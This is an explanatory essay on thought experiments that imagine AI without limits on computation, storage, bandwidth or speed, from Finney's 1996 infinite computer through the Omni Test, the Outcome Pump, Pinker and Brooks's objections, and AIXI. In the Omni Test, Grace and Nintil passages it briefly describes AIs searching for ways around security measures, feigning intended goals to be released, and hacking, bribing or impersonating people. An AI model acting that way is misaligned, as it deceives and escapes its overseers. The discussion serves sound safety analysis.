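# The "frictionless" AI: unlimited computation, storage and bandwidth as a limiting case in arguments about superintelligence

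## The idealised AI and the words needed to discuss it

A frictionless AI is an imagined AI with unlimited computation, storage and bandwidth, which thinks and acts in zero time. Writers on AI risk reason about such a system, or about one that lacks only some of the usual limits, because the extreme case seems to show what a very capable AI would do with the goal its makers gave it, and how much a small error in that goal would matter. The name comes from the frictionless plane of school physics and is a descriptive label, not an established term.

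An early example of this reasoning is *Infinitely fast computer* (Finney 1996), a message that the programmer and cryptographer Hal Finney sent on 11 October 1996 to the Extropians list, an email forum for enthusiasts of radical future technology. Finney imagined that a genie gives the reader a computer with infinite memory. It runs programs written in ordinary languages such as C or Lisp, and every program that finishes at all finishes instantly. He asked how hard it would be for a typical programmer to make the machine pass the Turing test (to converse in text so well that a judge takes it for a person) or to make it superintelligent, how long the work would take, and what research would have to come first.

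Finney was mainly interested in computers that people might one day own. He expected nanotechnology to produce computers that were enormously fast and parallel but still finite, and he wanted to know how hard AI would still be once hardware was no longer the obstacle. An unlimited machine helps answer that question because a task that stays hard on it will not be solved by buying a bigger computer.

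The replies disagreed about how much work would remain. William Kitchen (1996) thought an occasional programmer like himself might need weeks, and a first-class one perhaps only hours. His plan was to write a population of competing programs, let them evolve, and restart with changes whenever they stagnated. John K Clark (1996) suggested simulating the early Earth under every possible starting condition until some run produced intelligent life. He granted that the machine would make every possible task easy but would leave some things impossible. Clark also reported a calculation by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler that simulating every brain that lived before humanity would take about 10^38 machine instructions, and added that a factory-sized nanotechnology computer could execute them in about two years. On those figures, the evolutionary plan would not strictly need an infinite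 machine.

The economist Robin Hanson (1996) pointed to a gap in such plans. He asked how a programmer would find or use any clever creatures that evolved inside a simulation, and how anyone would know beforehand which simulations would produce them. A year later Finney himself was still sceptical, and found it hard to name even the first program he would write. One candidate was Tierra, an artificial-life program in which small pieces of code compete to reproduce, but he suspected that it would produce a tangle that took years to study and might contain human-level minds that nobody could recognise. Neither side could test its guess, but a faster machine does not make Hanson's questions easier, because they concern what to compute and how to interpret the result.

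### Four limits and a delivery van

Finney's machine has unlimited computation and storage. A frictionless AI also has unlimited bandwidth, and its actions take no time. It is easy to switch between the two ideas without noticing.

A driver can visit twenty houses in about 2.4 × 10^18 different orders. With unlimited computation, the AI can compare all of them and choose the best route before the driver leaves, but it cannot work out from yesterday's map that a road flooded overnight. With unlimited storage, it can keep every customer order, map and traffic record ever made, but these don't include a decision that a customer made this morning and no one has recorded yet.

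Bandwidth is the amount of data that a connection carries per second. With no limit on it, the AI can watch every traffic camera in the city at once. The pictures still arrive slightly late, because latency, the delay between sending a signal and its arrival, is a separate matter. A customer who takes ten minutes to answer a text message also takes ten minutes on any connection. Zero-time action is what finally gets the van out of the traffic: the groceries stand on all twenty doorsteps at the moment the plan is complete. (They may still be the wrong groceries.)

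Without zero-time action, the AI can plan a perfect route, but its van must still wait at red lights. It may finish somewhat earlier than a good human dispatcher would, but unlimited thinking doesn't give it unlimited power to act. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, separated thinking from acting in his own version of Finney's puzzle on the same list. He gave his programmer an arbitrarily powerful computer, then added camera eyes, microphones and robot arms. Some later thought experiments grant both abilities together. Under the Omni Test, for instance, an AI must stay safe even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome.

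### Laplace's demon and the speeded-up mind

The best-known precursor of the frictionless AI is Laplace's demon. In *Essay on probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of everything in it at one instant, and that is vast enough to analyse these data. Nothing in the past or future would be uncertain to it. He thought that astronomy gave people a feeble idea of this intelligence, but that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it.

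Laplace's demon has complete data and unlimited analysis, while Finney's computer has only the analysis. The demon also doesn't act, so Armstrong adds an agent that does in *General Purpose Intelligence*, a paper arguing that high intelligence can go with almost any goal. He places the demon outside the universe as an adviser and an obedient agent inside to carry out its advice. He discusses this pair alongside AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfect planner that nobody can compute, and describes both as impossible in practice.

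Bostrom's "speed superintelligence" is the bounded counterpart. It does what a human mind does, only much faster, and the speed-up is always some finite number. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the passage of Bostrom's 2014 book that gives the scale. At ten thousand times human speed, a simulated brain reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon; at a million times, it does a thousand years' intellectual work in one working day. If a friend drops a teacup, the faster-thinking mind at ten thousand times watches it sink for several hours, with time to order a replacement, read some papers and take a nap. (Several hours is generous. A fall of one metre lasts about 0.45 seconds, which comes to an hour and a quarter.)

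If the replacement cup arrives the next day, the mind that ordered it waits for what feels like 27 years. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this chapter, a speed superintelligence might cope with such a slow world by being very small or by living in a virtual one. *Superintelligence 6*, from the same series, notes the writer Kevin Kelly's objection that faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon hold it back. A step that limits the speed of a whole process is called a bottleneck.

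An AI's speed also does not settle how well it thinks. In *Genius dogs*, Bostrom (1997) asked the Extropians whether a human brain would become a superintelligence just by running fast enough, and whether a dog's would. Anders Sandberg (1997) replied that speed lets a mind solve more problems in a given period but does not improve its solutions, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia. Finney held that an average person with unlimited time would never arrive at general relativity. Bostrom answered that any patient person with enough scrap paper can carry out the steps of any program, and that twenty well-trained, speeded-up poodles could do the same. If the program is intelligent, the whole arrangement behaves intelligently.

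These positions are closer than they look, because Sandberg accepted that the intelligence of the kennel would sit at a higher level than the dogs. The remaining disagreement is over whether a suitable program is easy to find. Bostrom guessed that a clever person might discover one in a few months, or even in an afternoon.

### What "efficient" means

Bostrom explained that nobody had found the program yet because it would be so inefficient as to be useless in practice. He was using the engineer's sense of efficiency, which is output per unit of time, memory or energy. Armstrong uses a similar sense when he proposes "efficiency" as a better word for intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. The engineer's sense is no help in comparing programs on a frictionless AI, because a program that wastes a trillion steps finishes at the same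 moment as one that wastes none.

Writers on AI risk usually use "efficiency" in a different sense. Arbital, an online encyclopedia whose AI articles are largely by Eliezer Yudkowsky, defines it in the entry *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* as a relation between an agent and an observer. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to a person if that person cannot predict the direction of its errors. The agent may well be wrong about the number of hydrogen atoms in a star, but nobody should be able to say beforehand that its estimate will be ten per cent too high, because any reasoning that reveals the bias is also available to the agent. Arbital compares this to the share prices of large companies, which can be badly wrong even though hardly anyone can reliably predict a ten per cent correction within the month.

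Instrumental efficiency applies the same idea to choices. An agent is instrumentally efficient relative to a person if that person cannot think of a strategy that would serve the agent's goals better than the one it picks. Suppose someone predicts that an AI whose only goal is paperclips will follow plan X, and a listener thinks of plan Y, which seems to yield more paperclips. The listener can conclude that X is a poor prediction, unless Y has a hidden flaw or X is better than it looks, but cannot conclude that the AI will follow Y, because there may be a better plan that neither of them has thought of. Companies do not meet this standard, and Arbital observes that a firm's share price often jumps when it dismisses a chief executive whom many traders had long considered a mistake.

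Neither kind of efficiency requires a frictionless AI. Arbital's *Superintelligent* says that a superintelligence would be bounded, neither all-knowing nor able to achieve every outcome, but that this doesn't make it safe, just as a flame-retardant suit won't protect someone from a supernova even though its heat is finite. Unlimited computation doesn't guarantee efficiency either, since the van's dispatcher, however much it computes, will do worse than a neighbour who happened to see the flood.

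In the discussion under Arbital's entry on efficiency, people disagree about how much depends on the assumption. One commenter objects that few arguments about superintelligence depend on epistemic efficiency, and that the safety problem does not change in kind when an AI becomes better than people at everything. The commenter thinks that assuming it is better at everything even makes the problem easier. A respondent defends efficiency as a compact answer to people who imagine a brilliant AI overlooking the obvious, but concedes that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion needs. Another comment offers a proof that every superintelligence is efficient, on the grounds that if people could predict an error in its estimates, it could too, and would correct the error. The proof works only if a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own mistakes in every domain,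 which is close to what the proof is meant to establish.

Efficiency is also one level on a longer scale of ability. *Superintelligent* gives a short version of the scale, from infrahuman to optimal, and Yudkowsky's fuller version adds rough dates, mostly from computer chess.

| Level | Performance compared with people | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | Can do nothing that its operators cannot | Chess in 1966, against a master |
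| Infrahuman | Weaker, with some surprising moves | Chess in 1986 |
| Par-human | Wins some games and loses others | Chess on a home computer in 1991, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | Equals exceptional players | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Gains nothing from human advice | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far better, in ways that baffle experts | Go in 2017, first signs |
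| Optimal | Cannot improve | Draughts by 2007 |

Arbital's entry on efficiency is more cautious about chess. It says that an ordinary player should treat a modern program as efficient, but that when a move looks like a mistake to the best human players, they may be right.

The levels do not always come in this order. A person can quickly learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a program can be optimal without being superhuman, and a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a competent opponent. Extra computation does not help once play is perfect. *Superintelligent* adds the qualification that a superintelligence that badly wanted to win a real game against a person might sabotage the opponent. Its options would then include actions outside the game, where there is much more room to exceed human ability.

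### Limiting case and limit system

Whether conclusions about a frictionless AI carry over to powerful but finite systems depends partly on what sort of idealisation it is. In *Approximation and Idealization* (2012), the philosopher of science John Norton calls an inexact description of a real system an approximation, and reserves "idealization" for a second system, real or fictitious, whose properties supply that description.

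Friction supplies one of his examples. A body of unit mass falls through a thin medium, and its speed v obeys dv/dt = g − kv, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and k is a small friction coefficient. Starting from rest, its speed is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

Early in the fall, v = gt is very nearly right. Using that formula for the real body is an approximation, whereas someone who describes another body, falling in a vacuum, for which v = gt holds exactly, has introduced an idealization. Both work equally well here for a while. With k at 0.01 per second, the formula is off by about half a per cent after one second, but after a hundred seconds the real body moves at only 63 per cent of the speed the formula gives, and it can never exceed g/k. Whether we can leave friction out therefore depends on what we want to know about the fall.

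Norton considers a capsule, a cylinder of radius 1 and length a with a hemisphere on each end. Its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. As a grows, the end caps matter less and the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 2. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good stand-in for a very long capsule.

Stretching a sphere of radius 1 in one direction only produces an ellipsoid that reaches a distance a from its centre. Its volume is 4πa/3, and for large a its surface area is close to π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume tends to 3π/4, or about 2.36. The shape at infinity, however, is the same infinite cylinder as before, with a ratio of 2. The two values differ because every finite ellipsoid tapers along its whole length, while the infinite cylinder does not taper at all. Using the cylinder to estimate the ratio for long ellipsoids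 would therefore give a figure about 15 per cent too low, and making the ellipsoids longer would not remove the error.

As a sphere's radius r grows, its ratio of surface area to volume, 3/r, tends to zero. But an infinite sphere with a ratio of zero cannot exist, because a sphere consists of points at an equal distance from a centre, and no point is infinitely far away. In physics, every finite chain of masses and springs conserves energy, but Norton shows that an infinite chain can start moving spontaneously.

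The same distinction between a limiting case and a limit system applies to AI. The limiting case is what a sequence of ever more capable systems tends towards as someone relaxes a limit on them, for example by repeatedly doubling the computer's speed. The limit system is a single imagined machine with no limit. The philosopher Steinhart (2007), in *Infinitely Complex Machines*, considers infinite machines worth studying as upper bounds on finite ones, whether or not any exist. However, an upper bound can be far from the thing it bounds, and the infinite machine may also do things that no machine in the sequence does.

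Finney's computer appears to be a case of this. Bostrom doubted in 1997 that it was logically consistent, because an ordinary PC connected to it could determine within a second whether any given program would ever finish, which no ordinary computer can do for all programs. Gregory Sullivan (1997) replied that "infinitely fast computer" could mean several different machines, at least one of which has a precise and apparently consistent mathematical definition. Finney answered that the machine did not exist anyway and that he was asking how hard it would be to find a method for creating intelligence. This answer is fair as long as the method also works on machines that are merely very fast, which his first message had named as the most interesting outcome. But that message also invited tricks that work especially well on an infinitely fast computer, and he would have learned nothing about the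 nanotechnology computers he had in mind from a trick that worked only there.

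## Thought experiments that remove an AI's limits

Finney imagined an unlimited computer to find out which part of building an AI would still be hard if hardware were not a problem. Writers on AI risk have since removed an AI's limits to test whether a design is safe, to find out whether anyone understands a problem, and to illustrate how a badly chosen goal can end in disaster. None of these uses requires an unlimited AI to exist or is evidence that one ever will. A sound objection to one use may not apply to the others.

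### The Omni Test

In *Omnipotence test for AI safety* (2016), Yudkowsky proposes a way to judge the design of an advanced AI. The designers imagine that their AI suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it, and then work out what it would do. If it would do serious harm, they treat this as a bug and change the design, however unlikely they think the AI is to ever have such power. A design passes if the AI would go on doing what its designers want, or would at least stop without hurting anyone.

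Yudkowsky argues that a program that would hurt people if it had the power is faulty, and that its programmers could have written a different one. He compares the fault to one in rocket software. Suppose NASA's engineers discovered that a particular alignment of four planets would crash a rocket's code and blow up its engines. They would fix the code even if no such alignment were due for a hundred years, because they would conclude that it mishandles a general class of situations and that the alignment is only the example they noticed.

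Programmers can rely on pausing an AI when they see a sudden gain in ability only if no gain comes faster than they can react. Yudkowsky would have the AI itself check for abilities that nobody has approved, and pause when it finds one. He also prefers a list of permitted actions to a list of forbidden ones, because each new ability brings options that nobody thought to forbid, while a list of permitted actions rules them out until somebody adds them. He thinks an AI has a bug if it searches for a way around a security measure at all, even if its makers are sure the search will find nothing.

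The argument rests on Yudkowsky's doubt that anyone can be very confident of a ceiling on an advanced AI's power, or of the shortest time in which it could react. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment*, an essay on the assumptions that AI safety researchers carry over from other fields, similarly claims that nobody has yet found a bound on how far an AI could reshape the world in one uninterruptible step, apart from the very loose limits set by physics.

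Estimates of an AI's real abilities are still useful for planning what Yudkowsky treats as a second line of defence. The designers first assume that all physical barriers will fail, and make the AI safe without them. They then assume that this design has failed, and add barriers that might hold an AI of realistic power. For example, if they have designed an AI that does not want unapproved contact with the outside world, they can also put its computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and check that there are no phone masts nearby.

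If the argument works, designers learn which faults to fix, but not whether a design with such a fault will hurt anyone, since an AI that would be dangerous with unlimited power may be harmless with the power it has. A design that passes the test may also still be unsafe. As in Norton's warning about limits, the limit system can be safe even though the systems leading up to it are not. A driver who knows almost everything might still hit a pedestrian, even though one who knows everything never would. Yudkowsky's fuller wording avoids this problem because he wants the AI to stay harmless whatever knowledge or ability it gains, including at every level below the limit.

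Many ordinary machines would fail the Omni Test. A robot lawnmower is safe largely because it is slow, light and unable to climb stairs, and people don't worry about what it would do if it could go anywhere. Some critics think that limits can protect people from an AI in the same way. In one online exchange, they discussed an AI with several parts that might gain power unequally. Suppose one part proposes plans and another checks them. If only the proposing part suddenly gained unlimited knowledge, it could find plans that only looked harmless. The critics did not claim that the AI would be safe in that case, but they thought such a large gap unlikely, and one held that engineers could say fairly precisely how small the gap had to be. A defender of the test asked them to state the assumption that would make an AI safe in practice if it misbehaves when the gap is large.

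If engineers can measure the gap and keep it small, relying on it is no more reckless than relying on the strength of a bridge. But an AI's abilities may change with every round of training, which would make earlier measurements a poor guide. The Omni Test is most useful where nobody can measure the gap, or where measurements soon go out of date.

It also makes the AI less useful. An AI that pauses whenever it gains an ability is not much use in a job where it learns something every hour. An AI limited to a list of permitted actions cannot carry out a solution that nobody thought to list, and finding such solutions may be why people want the AI.

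Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, argues that a trade-off of this kind is probably unavoidable. He considers a machine with the power, knowledge and goodness that theologians attribute to God, each as great as physics allows. He doubts that any machine can have all three at that level, because physical systems seldom reach the best possible value of several things at once. One real conflict between power and goodness would prove him right, while his opponents would need to rule out every possible conflict. That makes conflict a reasonable default assumption, but it doesn't show that one exists. Even if Barta is right, a machine could fall a little short on every count and still be both very powerful and harmless. Yudkowsky's test doesn't require perfection either, since an AI can pass it by shutting itself down when it notices something odd,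 even though it gives up nearly all its power by doing so.

When Yudkowsky asked Robin Hanson what he would do with unlimited power, Hanson said he approved of people planning for such a situation, although he thought it rather unlikely. He worried that if enough people overestimated its chances, they would neglect other important scenarios. This is a reason to limit how much effort goes into the all-powerful case, but it doesn't justify leaving a known fault in a design.

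### Unbounded analysis

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe gave what he considered a mathematical demonstration that no machine could play chess. He was writing about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing automaton that he rightly suspected of hiding a human player. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic, as in Charles Babbage's proposed calculating machine, because each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he argued, no move follows necessarily from the position on the board, and the opponent's free choice would upset any sequence built into the gears.

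The mathematician Claude Shannon published a method for perfect chess in 1950. The machine lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a loss or a draw. It then works backwards from the endings, choosing the best move for whichever side is to play. This tree of moves contains everything the opponent could do, so the opponent's free choice is no obstacle. The tree is finite if a game counts as drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, so the search must end. Shannon estimated that there are around 10^120 possible games, too many for any real computer to search, so he went on to practical shortcuts, such as looking a few moves ahead and counting the pieces. It took several further ideas before IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

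Shannon's exhaustive search is an example of unbounded analysis, which means working out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer. Researchers who apply the method to AI safety accept that such an answer may be decades away from a practical one. They look for it anyway, because any program that solves a problem on a real computer would also solve it on an unlimited one. If nobody can write a program that solves the problem even there, computing power isn't what they lack. Nobody knows how to write a program that would be a benevolent AI on an unlimited computer. (AIXI, the perfect planner that nobody can compute, suggests that people do know how to specify one that is very good at collecting rewards.)

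Machine learning complicates this advice. Engineers can train a program to recognise faces without being able to say what makes a face recognisable, so they may have a working program before anyone understands the problem. The logic still holds, because the training procedure is itself a program that would run on an unlimited computer. But the main practical lesson of the chess example, that people must understand a problem before they can solve it, is less certain.

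Imagining an unlimited computer can also clear up confusion about aims. Yudkowsky recalls that when he was younger, he thought it might be best to become as intelligent as possible, as quickly as possible. Then he imagined having infinite computing power and realised that he could go on enlarging his mind forever. Aiming for more intelligence was no longer an adequate answer. He had to ask how fast a mind ought to grow and what a good life for it would be, which he had been able to put off when he assumed finite hardware.

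People who use unbounded analysis acknowledge several ways it goes wrong. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes that a trial run would expose may go unnoticed. Results from a very unrealistic setting may not carry over to realistic ones. A theorist can also invent a term for something he does not understand. For instance, he might say that an ideal chess program picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness", and realize that he has explained nothing only when he tries to write the code that calculates it. Similarly, a theorist with a formula for an AI sealed off from the world may want to extend it to an AI that can damage its own hardware, say by dropping an anvil on its head. He may add a term for "effects on the AI itself" without ever saying how to compute it.

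A subtler mistake is to assume away the difficulty being studied. Suppose researchers want to know how an AI could design its own successor and be confident that the successor would keep the same goals. With unlimited computation, the AI could simulate the successor exactly and see what it does. But an AI must be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so this solution works only for AIs that build weaker successors, and the researchers want to understand AIs that improve themselves. A paper that was too easy to write may have made this mistake. The recommended remedy is to identify what went wrong and turn it into a new requirement, in this case that the AI must be able to approve a successor without knowing every action it will take. Researchers worked on this problem only on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to write a running demonstration, and even their best solution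 did not satisfy them.

### The outcome pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky illustrates a wish that goes wrong with the Outcome Pump, an imaginary pocket device that contains a tiny time machine but no intelligence. The user specifies an outcome, and the device keeps resetting time until that outcome occurs. It cannot violate the laws of physics, and if the outcome is too unlikely, the device breaks down before producing it.

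The user can also make some outcomes more likely than others by setting a different chance of a reset for each. If an outcome ordinarily has probability p and the device resets it with probability r, its final probability is proportional to p(1 − r). A fair coin with a 99 per cent chance of a reset on heads and 1 per cent on tails will therefore land on tails 99 times in 100.

In Yudkowsky's story, the user is in a wheelchair and cannot reach his elderly mother in a burning building. The device does not understand English, so he identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the further she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. The device also resets almost every future in which someone presses its regret button, but a burning beam crushes the user before he can press it.

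Invented figures help to explain the result. Suppose that a firefighter carries the mother 20 metres away in one ordinary future in ten, and that an explosion throws her 200 metres in one future in 100,000. On a gentle setting, the device keeps one in a thousand of the futures with the firefighter and one in a hundred of those with the explosion, so the firefighter is still a thousand times as likely as the explosion. On a steep setting, it keeps one in a billion of the futures with the firefighter and one in a thousand of those with the explosion, which makes the explosion a hundred times as likely as the firefighter. The user wants the same thing both times, but the steep setting applies more optimisation pressure, which is how hard a system searches for options that score highly on its goal. Here the search consists only of repeated resets.

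Distance from the building is a proxy, a measurable goal that stands in for what the user wants. The user could add a rule against explosions, but in Yudkowsky's next version the mother falls from an upstairs window and breaks her neck. He would also prefer that she escape unhurt and without a terrible fright, and he would accept the death of the family dog to save her but perhaps not the death of a stranger. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the wisher's whole morality, which is finite but large.

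If the illustration works, a strong enough process can turn a harmless-sounding request into a catastrophe without malice, misunderstanding or any thought. The request sounds harmless, on this account, because people don't consider plans they would find horrifying. The illustration cannot show how often real goals fail this way, because Yudkowsky chose both the wish and the outcome. It also gives no reason to expect that someone will build such a device, or an AI that behaves like one.

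One reader objected that technology is never a black box of this kind, because engineers adjust a device at every stage until its users can get the effect they want. The psychologist Steven Pinker goes further in Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* (2018), an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*. He discusses AI versions of the story, such as one in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. He calls these stories self-refuting because they assume engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested, and an AI that can rewire human brains but makes elementary mistakes about its instructions. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and understanding what a speaker means to be part of intelligence, so engineers don't have to remember to add them.

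Yudkowsky answers that understanding a wish is different from wanting to fulfil it. In a note added to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* in May 2024, he complained that people were misrepresenting the essay as claiming that a superintelligence could not understand human values. He pointed out that the essay's Outcome Pump isn't an AI. His subject was the complexity of the goal that someone would have to get an AI to want, regardless of what the AI could understand.

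The same disagreement came up in arguments over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Some readers object that a superintelligence would know what its makers wanted. Defenders reply that it would know and not care, just as people know that natural selection shaped them to leave as many descendants as possible, yet very few organise their lives around it.

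Pinker himself makes the same distinction between goals and intelligence when he argues that a clever machine need not want to dominate anybody. If the two are separate, intelligence alone does not guarantee that an AI will care about the town below the dam. His point about testing is harder to answer, because the pump's user gets one wish, in an emergency, whereas AI developers can make many attempts and study weaker systems first. How much this helps depends on whether a system that behaves well while it is weak and being tested will keep doing so later.

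Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that AI systems will get their goals the way the pump does. Someone who writes down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child who draws a face from memory may leave out the nose. A system that learns from examples rarely makes this kind of mistake. Image generators trained on photographs, for example, reliably produce faces with noses. Grace therefore thinks the difference between learned goals and human ones may be small. She adds that some difference must be tolerable, since people's values differ from one another's. She makes an important exception for a system that pretends to have the intended goals so that people will release it, because its real goals could be almost anything.

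Language models have made this dispute more concrete. One critic of Yudkowsky argues that a model able to judge outcomes roughly as people do would supply much of what the pump's user lacked. Yudkowsky replies that even a perfect judge would not be enough, because nobody knows how to make an AI pursue what the judge approves of. The two sides now largely agree that an AI could know what people value, but disagree about whether training can make it act on that knowledge.

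### Brooks and Pinker on intelligence without limit

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, thinks that removing limits spoils an argument about AI. "Nothing in the universe is without limit," he writes in *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (MIT Technology Review, 2017). He imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton, who sees it play films and church music and do sums at incredible speed. Newton knows nothing about electricity, so he might suppose that the phone will work forever, as a prism does, and wonder whether it can also turn lead into gold. Brooks believes that people make the same mistake about future AI, because they don't know how it would work and so don't know what it couldn't do. When he doubts their claims, they tell him that he fails to understand how powerful it will be. He says that such an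 argument can never be refuted and calls it a matter of faith.

This is a strong objection to forecasts that an AI will escape because it will find a way around any safeguard, since no safeguard can then count against the prediction. Some people who worry about AI agree. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay in favour of taking the risk seriously, points out that if an AI always finds a way by definition, there is little reason to study how. Defenders of the idea sometimes note that a person in the tenth century could never have foreseen air conditioning. Nintil replies that people today roughly know the laws of physics, and can already guess that a hostile AI would gather resources, hack, bribe and impersonate people.

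A designer who applies the Omni Test, however, makes a claim about what a particular program would do in an imagined situation, not a forecast, and other people can examine the program and disagree. Claims from unbounded analysis can also be refuted, as Poe's claim was by Shannon's description of his own search. Brooks's objection applies to anyone who uses the outcome pump as a prediction, but Yudkowsky built limits into the device and never suggested that it could exist.

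Pinker objects to the idea of intelligence behind these arguments. He says people treat intelligence as "a boundless continuum of potency", with animals having a little, humans more, and a future AI enough to do anything. He thinks intelligence is a collection of separate mechanisms, each serving particular goals in particular domains. Unlike Laplace's demon, he argues, a real thinker has to engage with the world one domain at a time. It gains knowledge by proposing explanations and testing them, which a faster algorithm cannot do alone.

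In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2022) replied by imagining an AI that is very fast but still finite. It says whatever Albert Einstein would have said, but thinks a thousand times faster. Given the physics that Einstein knew in 1904, it discovers special relativity in a few hours and general relativity a few days later, since the eleven years to 1915 shrink to about four days at that speed. Aaronson then adds speeded-up versions of other great minds, including Jane Austen and Pinker himself, and argues that together they would soon lead the world's intellectual life. He does not expect anyone to build AI like this, but wants to describe something that nearly everyone would call superintelligent and that should be possible if computation can reproduce what a brain does.

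Pinker objected that in many areas "Einstein was no Einstein", and that a faster Einstein would only have recommended world government in seconds instead of years. He also argued that the number of possible scientific theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes almost no difference, and that faster thinking would not shorten the experiments needed to choose between them. Aaronson replied that his example starts with Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts among the possible theories and only then increases the speed. He is right about this, but the experiments remain a bottleneck, as he had accepted from the start.

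Aaronson published a second round of debate with Pinker in *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*. Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, such as X-ray vision and super-speed, which anyone can define and would recognise on sight but which no dose of steroids will ever produce. Aaronson took this as a concession that superintelligence is a coherent idea, unlike a square circle. If it is like a perpetual motion machine, which makes sense but presumably can't exist, the only question is whether physics allows it. He sees no reason to think that people are near the physical maximum, because the width of the birth canal and the brain's energy supply restricted human intelligence. *The Problem*, a more recent statement of the case for alarm, similarly argues that connecting ten times as many chips is easier than widening the birth canal. It describes strong AIs as "well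 outside the human capability range", which is a large but finite advantage.

Both sceptics also pointed to the failings of AI at the time, and some of this evidence is now out of date. Brooks observed that a program able to label a photograph of people playing Frisbee could not determine whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Current chatbots answer such questions easily. The objection to limitless intelligence does not depend on these examples, because a system can be far better than the programs of 2017 and still be far from unlimited.

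Grace finds a similar gap between how ideal and real systems pursue goals. An agent that always did whatever best served its goal would have a reason to seek control of anything that might help. But perfect maximisation takes more computation than any physical system can manage, so she calls real goal-directed systems "pseudo-agents", which push towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. She imagines a scale that runs from an ordinary thermostat to one that also controls the windows and, much further along, to a system that buys research, influences culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Few customers would want that last system, and she expects the market to favour something milder. Still, she thinks humans already resemble maximisers enough to be alarming, even though they may not be very far along the scale.

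Nintil instead asks how dangerous an AI would be without exotic powers. The essay rules out advanced nanotechnology, runaway self-improvement, radical new science and any ability to manipulate people beyond that of the best human con artist. The AI still reacts quickly, forgets nothing and plans better than people do. Nintil finds these advantages sufficient for plausible disasters, but assumes that the AI has a harmful goal, so the essay leaves open whether a slightly wrong goal would be enough. The danger also depends on the AI's surroundings. In a modern city it can rent computers almost anonymously and impersonate people online, but in the middle of the Amazon jungle it could do nothing of interest.

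## Mathematical models of an agent with unlimited computation

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a computer science paper by Russell and Subramanian, names the ideal that Grace's "pseudo-agents" fall short of, as well as several lesser standards. The ideal is a perfectly rational agent, which at every instant chooses the action with the greatest expected utility given its information. Expected utility is the average value of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Choosing takes computation, and computation takes time, so perfectly rational agents can exist only in trivial environments.

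Unlimited computation removes that delay, so a frictionless AI would reason as the perfectly rational agent does. It would still know only what has reached its sensors, so the van's dispatcher could be perfectly rational and not know about the flood.

A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the choice that was right when it began to think. Russell and Subramanian give the example of a chess program that picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. The same program would be perfectly rational on Finney's computer. A program could instead try to make the best use of its thinking time, but deciding what to think about also takes time and is often harder than the original problem.

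Russell prefers a standard called bounded optimality, under which the goal is the best program that a particular machine can run in a particular kind of environment. *Defining Intelligence* (Russell, 2017) explains that a machine with finite speed and memory can run only a finite set of programs, so at least one of them must do as well as any other. Every finite machine therefore has a bounded-optimal program, even though no real program can be perfectly rational.

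The best program for a finite machine may behave quite differently from a perfect agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If players with unlimited computation know they will play exactly 100 rounds, they defect in the last one, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They therefore defect in the 99th as well, and so on back to the first. But Russell and Subramanian cite a theorem by Neyman that largely cooperative play can be stable if each player has limited memory, with fewer internal states than an exponential function of the number of rounds. Russell and Subramanian suspect, but have not proved, that designs meant for calculative rationality are a poor starting point for good bounded agents.

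### How AIXI works

AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, models a perfectly rational agent that does not know what world it is in. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003), a later exposition, begins by assuming unlimited computation and notes that this does not make AI trivial. Perfect chess becomes easy, but driving a car or surviving in the wild does not, because nobody has defined those problems precisely. Hutter offers AIXI as a way to define them.

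In each cycle, the agent sends an action to its environment and then receives a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Shane Legg and Hutter use the same set-up in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) and illustrate it with a game in which a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. With biased coins, another guess may be better, but the player has to discover the bias from the tosses.

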